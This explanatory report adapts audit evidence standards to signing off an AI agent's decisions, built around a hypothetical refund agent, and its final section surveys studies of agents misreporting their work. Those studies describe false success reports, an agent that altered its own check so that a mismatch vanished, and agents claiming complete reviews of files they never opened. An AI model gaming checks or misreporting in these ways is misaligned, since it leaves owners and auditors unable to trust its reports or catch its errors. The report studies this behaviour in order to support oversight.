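# Evidence Standards for Signing Off an AI System's Decisions

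## What an auditor signs off, and what counts as evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies give agents AI workflows, which are runs of work with a start, an end and an owner, such as handling a month of refund requests or a quarter's supplier invoices. Software called the harness runs the agent, calls the tools for it and usually writes the log, a time-ordered record of what the system did.

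Closeout is when the owner declares the workflow finished and accepts its decisions. The business then treats them as settled, and it becomes harder to recover a wrong payment or find a customer the agent wrongly turned away. So before closeout, somebody has to sign a statement that the decisions were correct and authorised.

Whoever signs off is doing an auditor's work, whatever their job title. That person may be an internal reviewer, who works for the company that runs the agent. Internal reviewers can usually get at every record, but they may answer to the same management as the team they are checking. An external auditor is more independent but depends on the company for most of what they read. The signer may also be a customer, such as a shop that buys refund handling as a service. Customers have the least access to the records. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which adapts audit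 practice to agents, Zhao (2026) advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain the records.

The signer makes a statement about one batch of past decisions, measured against the rules in force when the agent made them. The signer does not promise that the agent is safe or that next month will go as well. Zhao adds that, even when every record is present, the records cannot show what a person who approved an action understood at the time, and a finding that the agent followed a policy does not settle who is legally liable.

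### A month of refunds

In a hypothetical case, a retailer lets an AI agent decide refund requests. In one month the agent decides 12,000 requests, approving 9,000 and refusing 3,000. Under the retailer's policy R-4, a person must approve any refund above $200 in advance, and the approval must name the order and the amount. That month, 600 refunds are above $200. Of the 12,000 decisions, 2,400 depend on judgement, typically about whether the item was damaged. The other 9,600 depend on facts that can be checked against a record, such as the date of purchase.

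The auditor has four records to work with.

| Record | Who writes it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The harness, under the team that operates the agent | Requests, decisions and tool calls |
| Grant log | The authorisation server, which issues and stores permissions | Who allowed what, and when |
| Payment record | The payment processor, an outside company | Refunds paid, with amounts and times |
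| Order database | The retailer's order system | What each customer bought and paid |

### Four questions in one signature

With a single signature on this batch, an auditor confirms that the recorded actions happened, that the record contains every action the agent took, that each action needing permission was approved by someone authorized to approve it, and that each decision was right.

Auditors already have names for two of these, occurrence and completeness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States, includes both in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, among the assertions that managers make, explicitly or implicitly, when they present accounts. Occurrence means that recorded transactions took place, and completeness means that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. The same standard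 treats authorisation as something to test, and gives inspecting records for evidence of it as an example. Correctness has a looser counterpart in valuation, the assertion that the accounts show items at appropriate amounts. Valuation fits the refund agent poorly, because whether a scratched coffee machine counts as damaged is not a question about amounts.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. If the log has an entry for a $90 refund that the processor never paid, the log is wrong about occurrence, though it may be complete and the decision may have been good. If the processor paid a refund for which the log has no entry, completeness fails, and an auditor who reads only the log will never find out. A $350 refund for a television that did arrive smashed can be right on its merits and still lack the approval that R-4 requires. A refund can also have a manager's advance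 approval for the exact amount and still break the retailer's rules.

For this reason, evidence on one question cannot replace evidence on another. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the UK audit regulator FRC's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, treats proof that a company's stock exists as no substitute for proof of what the stock is worth. Similarly, in the refund case, a perfect set of 600 approvals would show that people allowed the large refunds, but not whether any of the 12,000 decisions was correct.

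The 3,000 refusals are a quarter of the month's decisions, and a wrong refusal is as much a wrong decision as a wrong payment. Refusals are easy to forget because they move no money, so the payment processor has no entry for them, and R-4 requires no approval for them.

### Why a good test score answers none of them

The agent's test results from before deployment, which an operator may offer as evidence, cannot show which of its later decisions were wrong. Suppose the refund agent had decided 98 per cent of a set of past requests correctly. If that rate carried over exactly, 240 of the month's decisions would be wrong. The score is also no evidence of occurrence, completeness or authorisation, because these concern events that happened after the test.

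Even as a forecast of correctness, the score is reliable only if the month's requests resemble the test set. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark his own group built. One part of it scores methods for spotting agents whose configuration gives them more privilege than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. A method that combines five rules gets an overall F1 of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. On single sources, the same method ranges from 0.411 to 0.961. A trivial rule that flags every configuration ranges from 0.154 to 0.763 because the proportion of bad configurations differs between sources. Zhao concludes that these results don't show the method will work in a new deployment. His example concerns a detector rather than an agent that makes decisions, but averaging hides variation in both kinds of score.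 A refund agent tested mostly on late deliveries could score well and still do badly in a month full of damage claims.

The auditor also needs to know whether the deployed agent is the one that was tested. Between test and deployment, a team may change the model, the tool definitions or the gate that holds back large payments. Zhao would have the auditor match identifiers for each of these in the records of the run itself before accepting that the deployed agent is the documented one.

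Configuration files have the same weakness as scores. In a teaching case Zhao constructed, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, but the only evidence is a list of the agent's tools and a configured approval step. He rates the statement undecidable on that evidence because a configuration contains no record of any email. Similarly, a setting in the refund agent's harness that sends every refund above $200 to a manager shows only what should have happened 600 times.

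Test results can still help the auditor plan the work at closeout. The PCAOB ties the amount of evidence an auditor needs to the risk of error, so if the agent did badly on damage claims in testing, the auditor has reason to examine the 2,400 judgement decisions more closely. A good result is a weaker reason to examine them less, because much may have changed since the test. The PCAOB urges similar caution about observation, in which an auditor watches staff carry out a procedure. The evidence covers only the time of the observation, and staff may work differently when they know they are being watched.

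### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

ISA 500 and AS 1105 both deal with audits of financial statements, so applying them to a refund agent is an analogy. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, is a closer fit. Zhao takes from it the rule that a practitioner must ask, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes both ISA 500 and ISAE 3000, is still gathering information on assurance over systems and controls. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), its staff will bring recommendations to the board in December 2026, and a June update proposed adding AI assurance to the board's catalogue of technology matters. For now, ISA 500 and AS 1105 offer the most developed vocabulary available.

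Both standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to quantity, and auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. Under the FRC's text, more evidence may not make up for poor quality, and under the PCAOB's, more evidence of the same type cannot. For example, the agent's log may hold 12,000 entries, but one writer produced them all. If that writer has a fault, a later entry is no more likely to expose it than the first.

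Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which consists of its relevance and reliability. Relevance is how the evidence bears on the question, and it depends partly on where the auditor starts. The FRC's text gives the example of a company's debts to suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the books overstate these debts can test the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects that the books understate them should look at unpaid invoices and later payments instead, because testing the recorded debts would not help. Similarly, an auditor who starts from the refund agent's log and looks for each payment is testing occurrence. To test completeness, she has to start from the payments.

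Reliability depends on where evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB offers some general rankings:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches her indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions.
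- The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

Asking people questions ranks low as audit evidence. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry of company staff as sufficient by itself, and there seems to be little reason to give an AI agent's answers more weight.

Neither standard says much about why outside evidence ranks higher, but the reason is that a company under audit often benefits from a flattering record and can produce one. Zhao focuses on who wrote a record and who could have changed it, so this reasoning applies to an agent without any assumption about motives. If a bug in the harness drops an entry, the log looks the same as if the action had never happened. The payment processor keeps its own records, which the bug doesn't affect.

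The FRC stresses that the ranking has exceptions. For example, an independent source may not be knowledgeable. The payment processor can confirm the amount and time of a refund but not whether the television was broken, so its independence helps the auditor very little on the 2,400 judgement decisions. The grant log is a middling case because the retailer owns the authorisation server, and how far the log counts as independent depends on whether the team that operates the agent can alter it. The order database's independence is also in question if the agent itself can write to it.

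Outside evidence can also lose some of its value if it passes through the company before reaching the auditor. Suppose the retailer's finance team downloads the processor's record and emails her a spreadsheet. A recent paragraph of AS 1105 requires the auditor to understand where the company got the data and what it did with them, and then either test whether the company modified them or test its controls over receiving and keeping them. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from the WICPA, an accountants' institute. In the refund case, it is simpler for the auditor to get the record directly from the processor.

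The FRC's text notes that when separate sources agree, they give more assurance together than each gives alone. When sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to do whatever further work will resolve the conflict. Missing information can also be evidence, for example if the team that runs the agent refused to hand over the grant log.

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version, and the board proposes that it take effect at least 18 months after approval. The existing standard should therefore apply to audits until about 2029.

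The direction of the change still matters for agents. The current text requires an auditor to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, while the draft would require her to evaluate them, as Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, explains in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft names five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility) and leaves the auditor to judge which of them matter for the purpose at hand. It also treats information as audit evidence only after the auditor has applied some procedure to it, so the refund agent's log is not yet audit evidence when it arrives from the operating team. The IAASB decided against rules for particular technologies, so the final text is unlikely to contain a clause on agent logs.

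### What reasonable assurance promises

An auditor who has gathered sufficient appropriate evidence can claim reasonable assurance. The FRC's text explains the term through audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements are materially misstated. Assurance is reasonable when the evidence has reduced that risk to an acceptably low level. The standard sets no number for "acceptably low" and leaves it to professional judgement.

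For the refund agent, the risk is that the auditor signs off a month in which the share of wrong decisions exceeds the tolerable error rate, which is the highest share at which she would knowingly sign. Reasonable assurance makes this unlikely. It does not guarantee that all 12,000 decisions were right, so a customer with a wrongly refused claim may still come forward the day after closeout.

The wording of the statement she signs determines how much room this leaves. "Few of the refund decisions were wrong" can be true despite some errors, but a single payment without a grant among the 600 would make "A person approved every refund above $200 in advance" false. Zhao's method concerns all-or-nothing statements like the second, and he expressly leaves materiality and sampling aside. The retailer needs both kinds of statement, and the auditor should know which one she is signing before she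 opens the log.

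## Writing down the claim and the test before reading any record

Suppose the team that operates the refund agent tells the auditor, "A person approves every refund." This is probably not literally true, but the error is harmless because R-4 requires a person's approval only above $200. The claim also leaves open which month it covers, which version of R-4 applies, what counts as approval and where the auditor should look for it. If she opens the records first, she will have to settle those points after seeing what the records show. She may then count a manager's "looks fine" in a chat window as approval because the month would otherwise fail.

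### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it applies
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which links possible findings to a verdict

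"Our agent is safe" fails this definition at once, because it names no policy to compare the agent's actions with.

In the teaching case, Zhao rewrites the firm's statement that a person approves every external email. The new claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a person to have approved the recipient and the attachment in advance. The records are the agent's log, the authorisation server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A customer who read only the original statement would have expected more, so Zhao advises operators to write their public claims in the auditable form from the start.

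The auditor can treat the refund team's sentence in the same way. She gets the text of R-4 in force that month, and if it changed mid-month, she writes two claims. She limits the actions to refunds above $200 and asks the retailer about cases the wording leaves open, such as two $150 refunds on one order. She takes the list of large refunds from the payment processor and the approvals from the grant log. The claim becomes: "For every refund above $200 that the agent paid this month, a person approved a grant before payment, and the grant named the order and the amount."

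A line on what the claim does not establish is also useful, and Zhao's worksheet has a space for one. In *Record Sufficiency*, a proposal for what the record of a single decision should contain, Brandes (2026) notes that another author, Brömme, makes such a limitation part of the claim itself. This is because people read status words too broadly, for example taking "accepted" to mean "true". For the large refunds, the line could read "A grant does not show that the customer was owed the money."

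### What ISAE 3000 requires first

The idea of settling these matters in advance comes from assurance work. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 Revised*, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if the subject matter is identifiable and can be measured consistently, the criteria are suitable and available to the report's users, and the evidence is obtainable. In Zhao's adaptation, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence.

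Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For the refund agent, reliability is the hardest to meet. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. A rule about the date of purchase easily meets this standard, but a rule about "damaged" goods may not, because two reviewers could disagree about the same scratched coffee machine. The IAASB also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. If the criteria suit only part of the subject matter, the practitioner can report on that part alone, provided the report does not mislead readers about its scope. The retailer might therefore get a signed statement that covers the 9,600 decisions that depend on checkable facts but excludes the 2,400 that depend on judgement.

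ISAE 3000 also limits changes of plan once the work has begun. It allows a weaker level of assurance, called limited assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the text, describes this level as carrying more risk of a wrong conclusion than reasonable assurance. But a practitioner must not switch to limited assurance because she cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance. If the terms change for a good reason, she still must not disregard evidence she already has. By the same logic, an auditor who has found a $350 refund without a grant must not raise the claim's threshold to $500 so that the refund no longer contradicts it.

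Zhao tells auditors to agree the decision rule with the operator before they examine records. The IAASB warns, however, that discussing detailed procedures with the party being audited can make the procedures too predictable. The auditor can follow both by telling the team that one large refund without a grant will contradict the claim, but not which judgement decisions she will review.

### Three verdicts

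For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao defines three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took at least one action in scope that broke the policy. Where the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms.
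- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the record that is missing.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the grant log is complete and holds no grant for one $350 refund, the claim about large refunds is contradicted, even if the auditor never traces the other 599. To support the claim, she must match all 600 refunds to grants and have grounds to think there was no 601st. Zhao proves that the agent's own log cannot provide those grounds. In his teaching case, one email had only a confirmation in the agent's chat window and no grant. That email contradicts the claim about March, even though the status of two other emails is unresolved.

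One exception disproves a claim that uses the word "every", so if the auditor suspects a problem, she can look first where an exception is most likely. She needs the full matching exercise only if she finds none.

### A lost record is not a violation

In the same case, the agent's log lists no grant for one email, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but someone may still have approved the email, so Zhao considers it an error to report a violation. The verdict on that email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. In the refund case, this protects a manager who did approve a payment from being accused because a disk failed. It also documents the failure, so the retailer has to deal with it.

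The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) sets a seemingly opposite rule for audit sampling. If an auditor cannot carry out her test, or a suitable alternative, on a sampled item, for example because documentation has been lost, she must count the item as an error. This keeps her from taking too much assurance from the sample, whereas Zhao's verdict is a finding about what happened.

The refund case uses both rules. If a grant is lost, the claim about large refunds cannot be decided. If a photograph is missing from a sampled damage claim and the auditor has no other way to check the decision, that decision counts as wrong, because otherwise the operating team could lower its error rate by losing files. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing.

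### Could the records settle the claim at all?

An intact log can still lack a field that a rule depends on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao's method extends, shows that if no relevant entry contains that field, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. Suppose the grant log stored who approved each refund and when, but not the amount. It could then hold 600 approvals without showing that any of them met R-4. The auditor can discover this from the log's format before she reads any entries.

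The framework has five dimensions, each tied to a question an auditor must answer:

| Dimension | Question | How a record can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent queried a database but omits the query |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a control blocked an email before the agent reworded it and sent it |
| Policy checkability | Can the records settle whether the action complied? | The log has no field for approval |
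| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues turn these into a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, and add a sixth question about what happens when logs are missing. An auditor could ask the operating team to fill it in before she agrees to any claim.

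The group also argues that keeping better records is practical. Its tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the result. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. These results are good evidence that the delay need not be an obstacle, but weaker evidence for the framework as a whole. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools, that they have not audited any one system from end to end, and that they offer no guidance on what score is sufficient on each dimension.

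### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make. The table gives the minimum evidence for each claim and what that evidence cannot establish.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the documented one | Identifiers in the run's records for the model, tool definitions and controls, all matching the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the system's controls |
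| The log contains every external action | Two-way reconciliation with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A grant from a person that covers each action and its details and was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information |
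| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and log history that match keys and a checkpoint in another party's hands, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
| An evaluation shows that the agent catches excess privilege | The exact object and tool version evaluated, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

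The row on following a policy matters most for the refund agent. A program can apply some of R-4's rules to an order record, but decisions about damage depend on what a photograph shows and what "damaged" means. Zhao's method covers only the rules a program can apply. Zhao also points out that the draft internet standard for agent identity he relies on for several rows lets each deployment decide what its policy contains. An operator that never wrote down a version of its policy therefore cannot make the claim that its agent followed the policy auditable by adopting the standard.

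The method has not been tested, and Zhao ran no agent for the email case. He says a test would need to involve planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict, how often they wrongly report a contradiction, and how long each check takes. Untested proposals are common in this field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, classes over 66 per cent of the audits it covers as concepts or proposals, and finds that most lack an independent external auditor. The logic of the three verdicts does not depend on a trial, but nobody yet knows whether two auditors using the same worksheet would agree.

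### How much error matters, and who decides

An auditor who wants to allow for some error needs the concept of materiality, which Zhao sets aside. The IAASB considers an error or omission material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that intended users make based on the report. Besides size, relevant factors include how many people the error affects, whether it breaks a law and whether it was intentional. Small errors can add up, so a practitioner may plan her work around a figure below the materiality threshold.

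If the retailer can tolerate errors in 2 per cent of the 2,400 judgement decisions, it can tolerate 48 errors. Errors scattered across the month may not change anyone's decision to accept the batch, but 48 wrong refusals of customers in one region might, and an error rate would not reveal that pattern. A claim about every action is false if there is even one exception, however little money it involves. A retailer that can accept a few missing grants should write that into the claim before anyone reads the grant log.

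The tolerable error rate is set by different parties in different fields. Under the FRC's sampling standard, the auditor sets it. In aviation, the regulator does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and contrasts it with AI developers, who had set their tolerance only implicitly, through the safeguards they chose. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that one rate cannot suit every use, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

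*Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a compromise for the EU AI Act, which requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number. The deployer declares a minimum pass rate and justifies it:

minimum pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerable drop)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard for the domain. If a provider claimed 99 per cent and the deployer would tolerate a drop of 3 points, the minimum would be 96 per cent, but a floor of 97 per cent would raise it to 97. The floor prevents a deployer from setting whatever rate its system reaches as the minimum. But many domains, probably including shop refunds, have no accepted floor.

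For the refund agent, it makes sense for the retailer's management to propose a rate and give reasons, and for the auditor to accept it or insist on a lower one, since she signs. The team that operates the agent should not choose the rate. It is just as important to set the rate before anyone sees the sample, because a rate chosen afterwards is not a test.

### When a structured argument suits better

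A statement such as "The refund agent can handle next month with less supervision" is about the future, so no record can settle it, and an assurance case is a better tool. This is a structured argument in which a developer or operator breaks a broad statement about a system into narrower ones and supports each with evidence and reasoning. Brandes compares the structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument, which separates the claim and the data from the warrant, the principle that justifies moving from the data to the claim. Toulmin's layout also includes backing for the warrant, qualifications, and conditions that would defeat the claim.

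In the refund example, the data could be this month's error rate, and the warrant would be that next month's requests will resemble this month's. The argument would fail if the retailer changed the model or began to sell fragile goods. Setting out the argument this way exposes an assumption about the future that isn't needed to audit past decisions.

An assurance case has no decision rule, so readers must judge for themselves whether the reasoning holds, and its author usually has a stake in the conclusion. It is therefore better suited to decisions about deploying an agent or widening its powers than to closeout, where auditable claims work better. The verdicts from closeout can then become data in the next assurance case.

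### The refund agent's four claims

The auditor and the retailer agree on four claims for the month, all under the version of R-4 then in force.

| Claim | Decisions covered | Records and their writers | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log and the payments agree | All 12,000 decisions in the log, and every refund the processor paid for the agent | Agent's log (harness); payment record (processor) | An approval with no payment of the same amount, or a payment with no matching approval |
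| 2. Every refund above $200 had a matching grant | The 600 refunds above $200 | Payment record (processor); grant log (authorisation server) | One such refund for which a complete grant log holds no advance approval of that order and amount |
| 3. Every amount and eligibility ruling follows R-4 | The 9,600 decisions that depend on checkable facts | Agent's log (harness); order database (order system) | One ruling that differs from the result of applying R-4 to the order's true details |
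| 4. At most 2% of the judgement decisions are wrong, at 95% confidence | The 2,400 judgement decisions | Agent's log (harness); fresh rulings on a random sample (independent reviewers) | A sample that shows an error rate reliably above 2% |

Claim 1 needs a rule about timing. The FRC's sampling standard gives the example of a customer who pays a bill just before the auditor's cut-off date, with the money arriving just after it. That is not an error in a test of whether the debt existed. Similarly, the processor may pay a refund the day after the agent approves it, so the auditor should decide beforehand how to treat approvals from the last day of the month. Claim 1 also covers refusals only in part, because the payment record can show that the agent paid nobody it had refused, but not that the log contains every refusal.

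The standard for Claim 3 can be zero errors in 9,600 decisions because a program can recompute every one. The result is only as reliable as the order database, so the auditor must first settle the doubt about the database's independence.

Claim 4 takes a different form because it concerns what Brandes would call unsettled matters, which neither inspection nor mechanically applying an agreed rule can decide. Some errors are likely, and a single error does not contradict the claim. The 95 per cent means that if more than 2 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the auditor's sampling plan would lead her to call the claim supported at most 5 times in 100. A sample with an error rate just under 2 per cent is therefore not enough to support the claim. In a similar IAASB example, the criteria allow 10 per cent errors, a test finds 9 per cent, and the practitioner may need to do more work. If the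 refund sample is too small to show whether the true rate is above or below 2 per cent, claim 4 is undecidable, and the missing evidence is a larger sample.

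## How far the agent's own report can be trusted

Agents usually report on their own work, but none of the refund agent's four claims rests on such a report. An agent may tell a customer that the refund is on its way, set a status field to "success" or write the owner a summary at the end of a job. The harness logs these messages alongside its record of tool calls, and the two can disagree. For example, the log may contain a message about a payment but no payment call.

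Reading an agent's report takes much less work than checking what the agent did, so an owner who wants to close a workflow quickly has a reason to accept the report unchecked. Several research groups have measured how often such reports are wrong.

### Success reported, task not done

A false success occurs when an agent reports a task as done but the state of the system shows it was not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of the refund. The conversation looks finished, so nobody investigates until the customer notices that the money never came.

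Advani studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, with agents built on eight model families. The benchmark compares the final state of the system with the state a correct run would produce, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. By that test, 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as reports of success and "I cannot" as admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels.

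False successes made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani does not claim that this checking caused the difference, and the telecom figure is based on 15 false successes in a single domain. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

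The second benchmark, AppWorld, sets tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret any wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani left them out. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and reported "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 per cent). These agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

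### What a report of success is worth

All these percentages are shares of failed runs, so they do not mean that half or three quarters of agents' reports are false. The 616 false successes on tau2-bench are about 6 per cent of all runs there.

Still, an auditor needs to know the share of failures that the agent reports as successes to work out how much a report of success should reassure her. In the retail tasks, 3,134 runs succeeded and 895 failed, so the odds of success were 3.5 to 1 before considering the agent's report. The agent reported success in about 425 of the failed runs. If it also reported success in every successful run, the odds of success given such a report would be 3,134 to 425, or 7.4 to 1. The report would then roughly double the odds, but about 12 per cent of the reported successes would still be failures.

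If an agent reports success in a share *f* of the cases where it fails, a report of success can raise the odds that it succeeded by a factor of at most 1/*f*.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share reported as successes | Most a report can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 2.2 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47–48% | 2.1 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | about 30 |
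| AppWorld, explicit status | 1,879 | 75.8% | 1.3 |

The share of reported successes that are false also depends on how often the agent fails. The two AppWorld designs recorded success for 2,014 runs, of which 1,425 (71 per cent) had failed. The share was this high largely because the older models failed most of their tasks.

If every failure comes with a report of success, the factor drops to 1 and the report provides no evidence of success. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares how models perform in different harnesses, examines all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of them, and all 35 stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had seen a discrepancy while checking and blamed it on something outside its own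 work, and the benchmark's grader failed the task on that same point.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the agent writing its own check, which it had to do because it could not see the grader's test. One task asked for a simulated game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent made real repairs that removed most of the mismatch, then made the rest disappear from its check by comparing one frame of its model with a different frame of the console's output. The harness prompted it to check every requirement again before finishing. It spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and again reported a perfect match, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

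This result comes from one model in one harness, and the same model passed the console task in another harness. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. If the refund agent misreads R-4 and then writes "checked against R-4", its check relied on the same misreading as its decision.

### Work reported, work not done

An agent can also misreport the work it did, even when the result happens to be right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, although every set was small enough for the models to read in full.

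In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed in its final response that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of response misleading. Together they make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, or a little over half of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, so no model reliably disclosed that its review was incomplete.

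The group had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 per cent, though their readers had been warned. In a further experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to subagents led them to read more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final response failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

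These rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the sets large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent reviewing a damage claim with two photographs has less to skip. However, "I reviewed both photographs" is the same kind of statement, and a complete log can disprove it by showing that the agent never opened one of them.

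Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this. The auditor doesn't need to determine the motive. *MCAIR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and correct such reports, defines the problem as a mismatch between the final report and the record of the run. It does not treat the mismatch as evidence of intent to deceive.

### Reports on real work

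Benchmarks may exaggerate the problem if their tasks are unusually hard, so evidence from ordinary use is helpful. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled developers' sessions with coding agents and compared one report from each session with the record of the work before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may still have been true.

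Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of claim go wrong using a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
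| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent player, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the older version |

In most of these cases the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the older version was healthy. An auditor who confirms one sentence of a report therefore learns little about whether the other sentences are true. The refund agent may give the right purchase date for an order and, in the same message, wrongly say that it paid the refund.

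The sample comes from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues do not present 37.24 per cent as a general rate for coding agents. A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a different denominator. It examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. In more than a quarter of those cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically while reporting that it had met the condition. An auditor should keep these findings in mind when she reads in an agent's report that a manager approved a refund.

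Tang and colleagues could count an episode only if the developer objected, so their data omit false reports that nobody noticed. Problems of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting grew as a share of them. The growth is not statistically significant for either type of coding tool alone, so it is weak evidence of a trend. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, agents also misrepresented their actions in 679 cases (10.3 per cent). One user discovered later that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it had reported updating.

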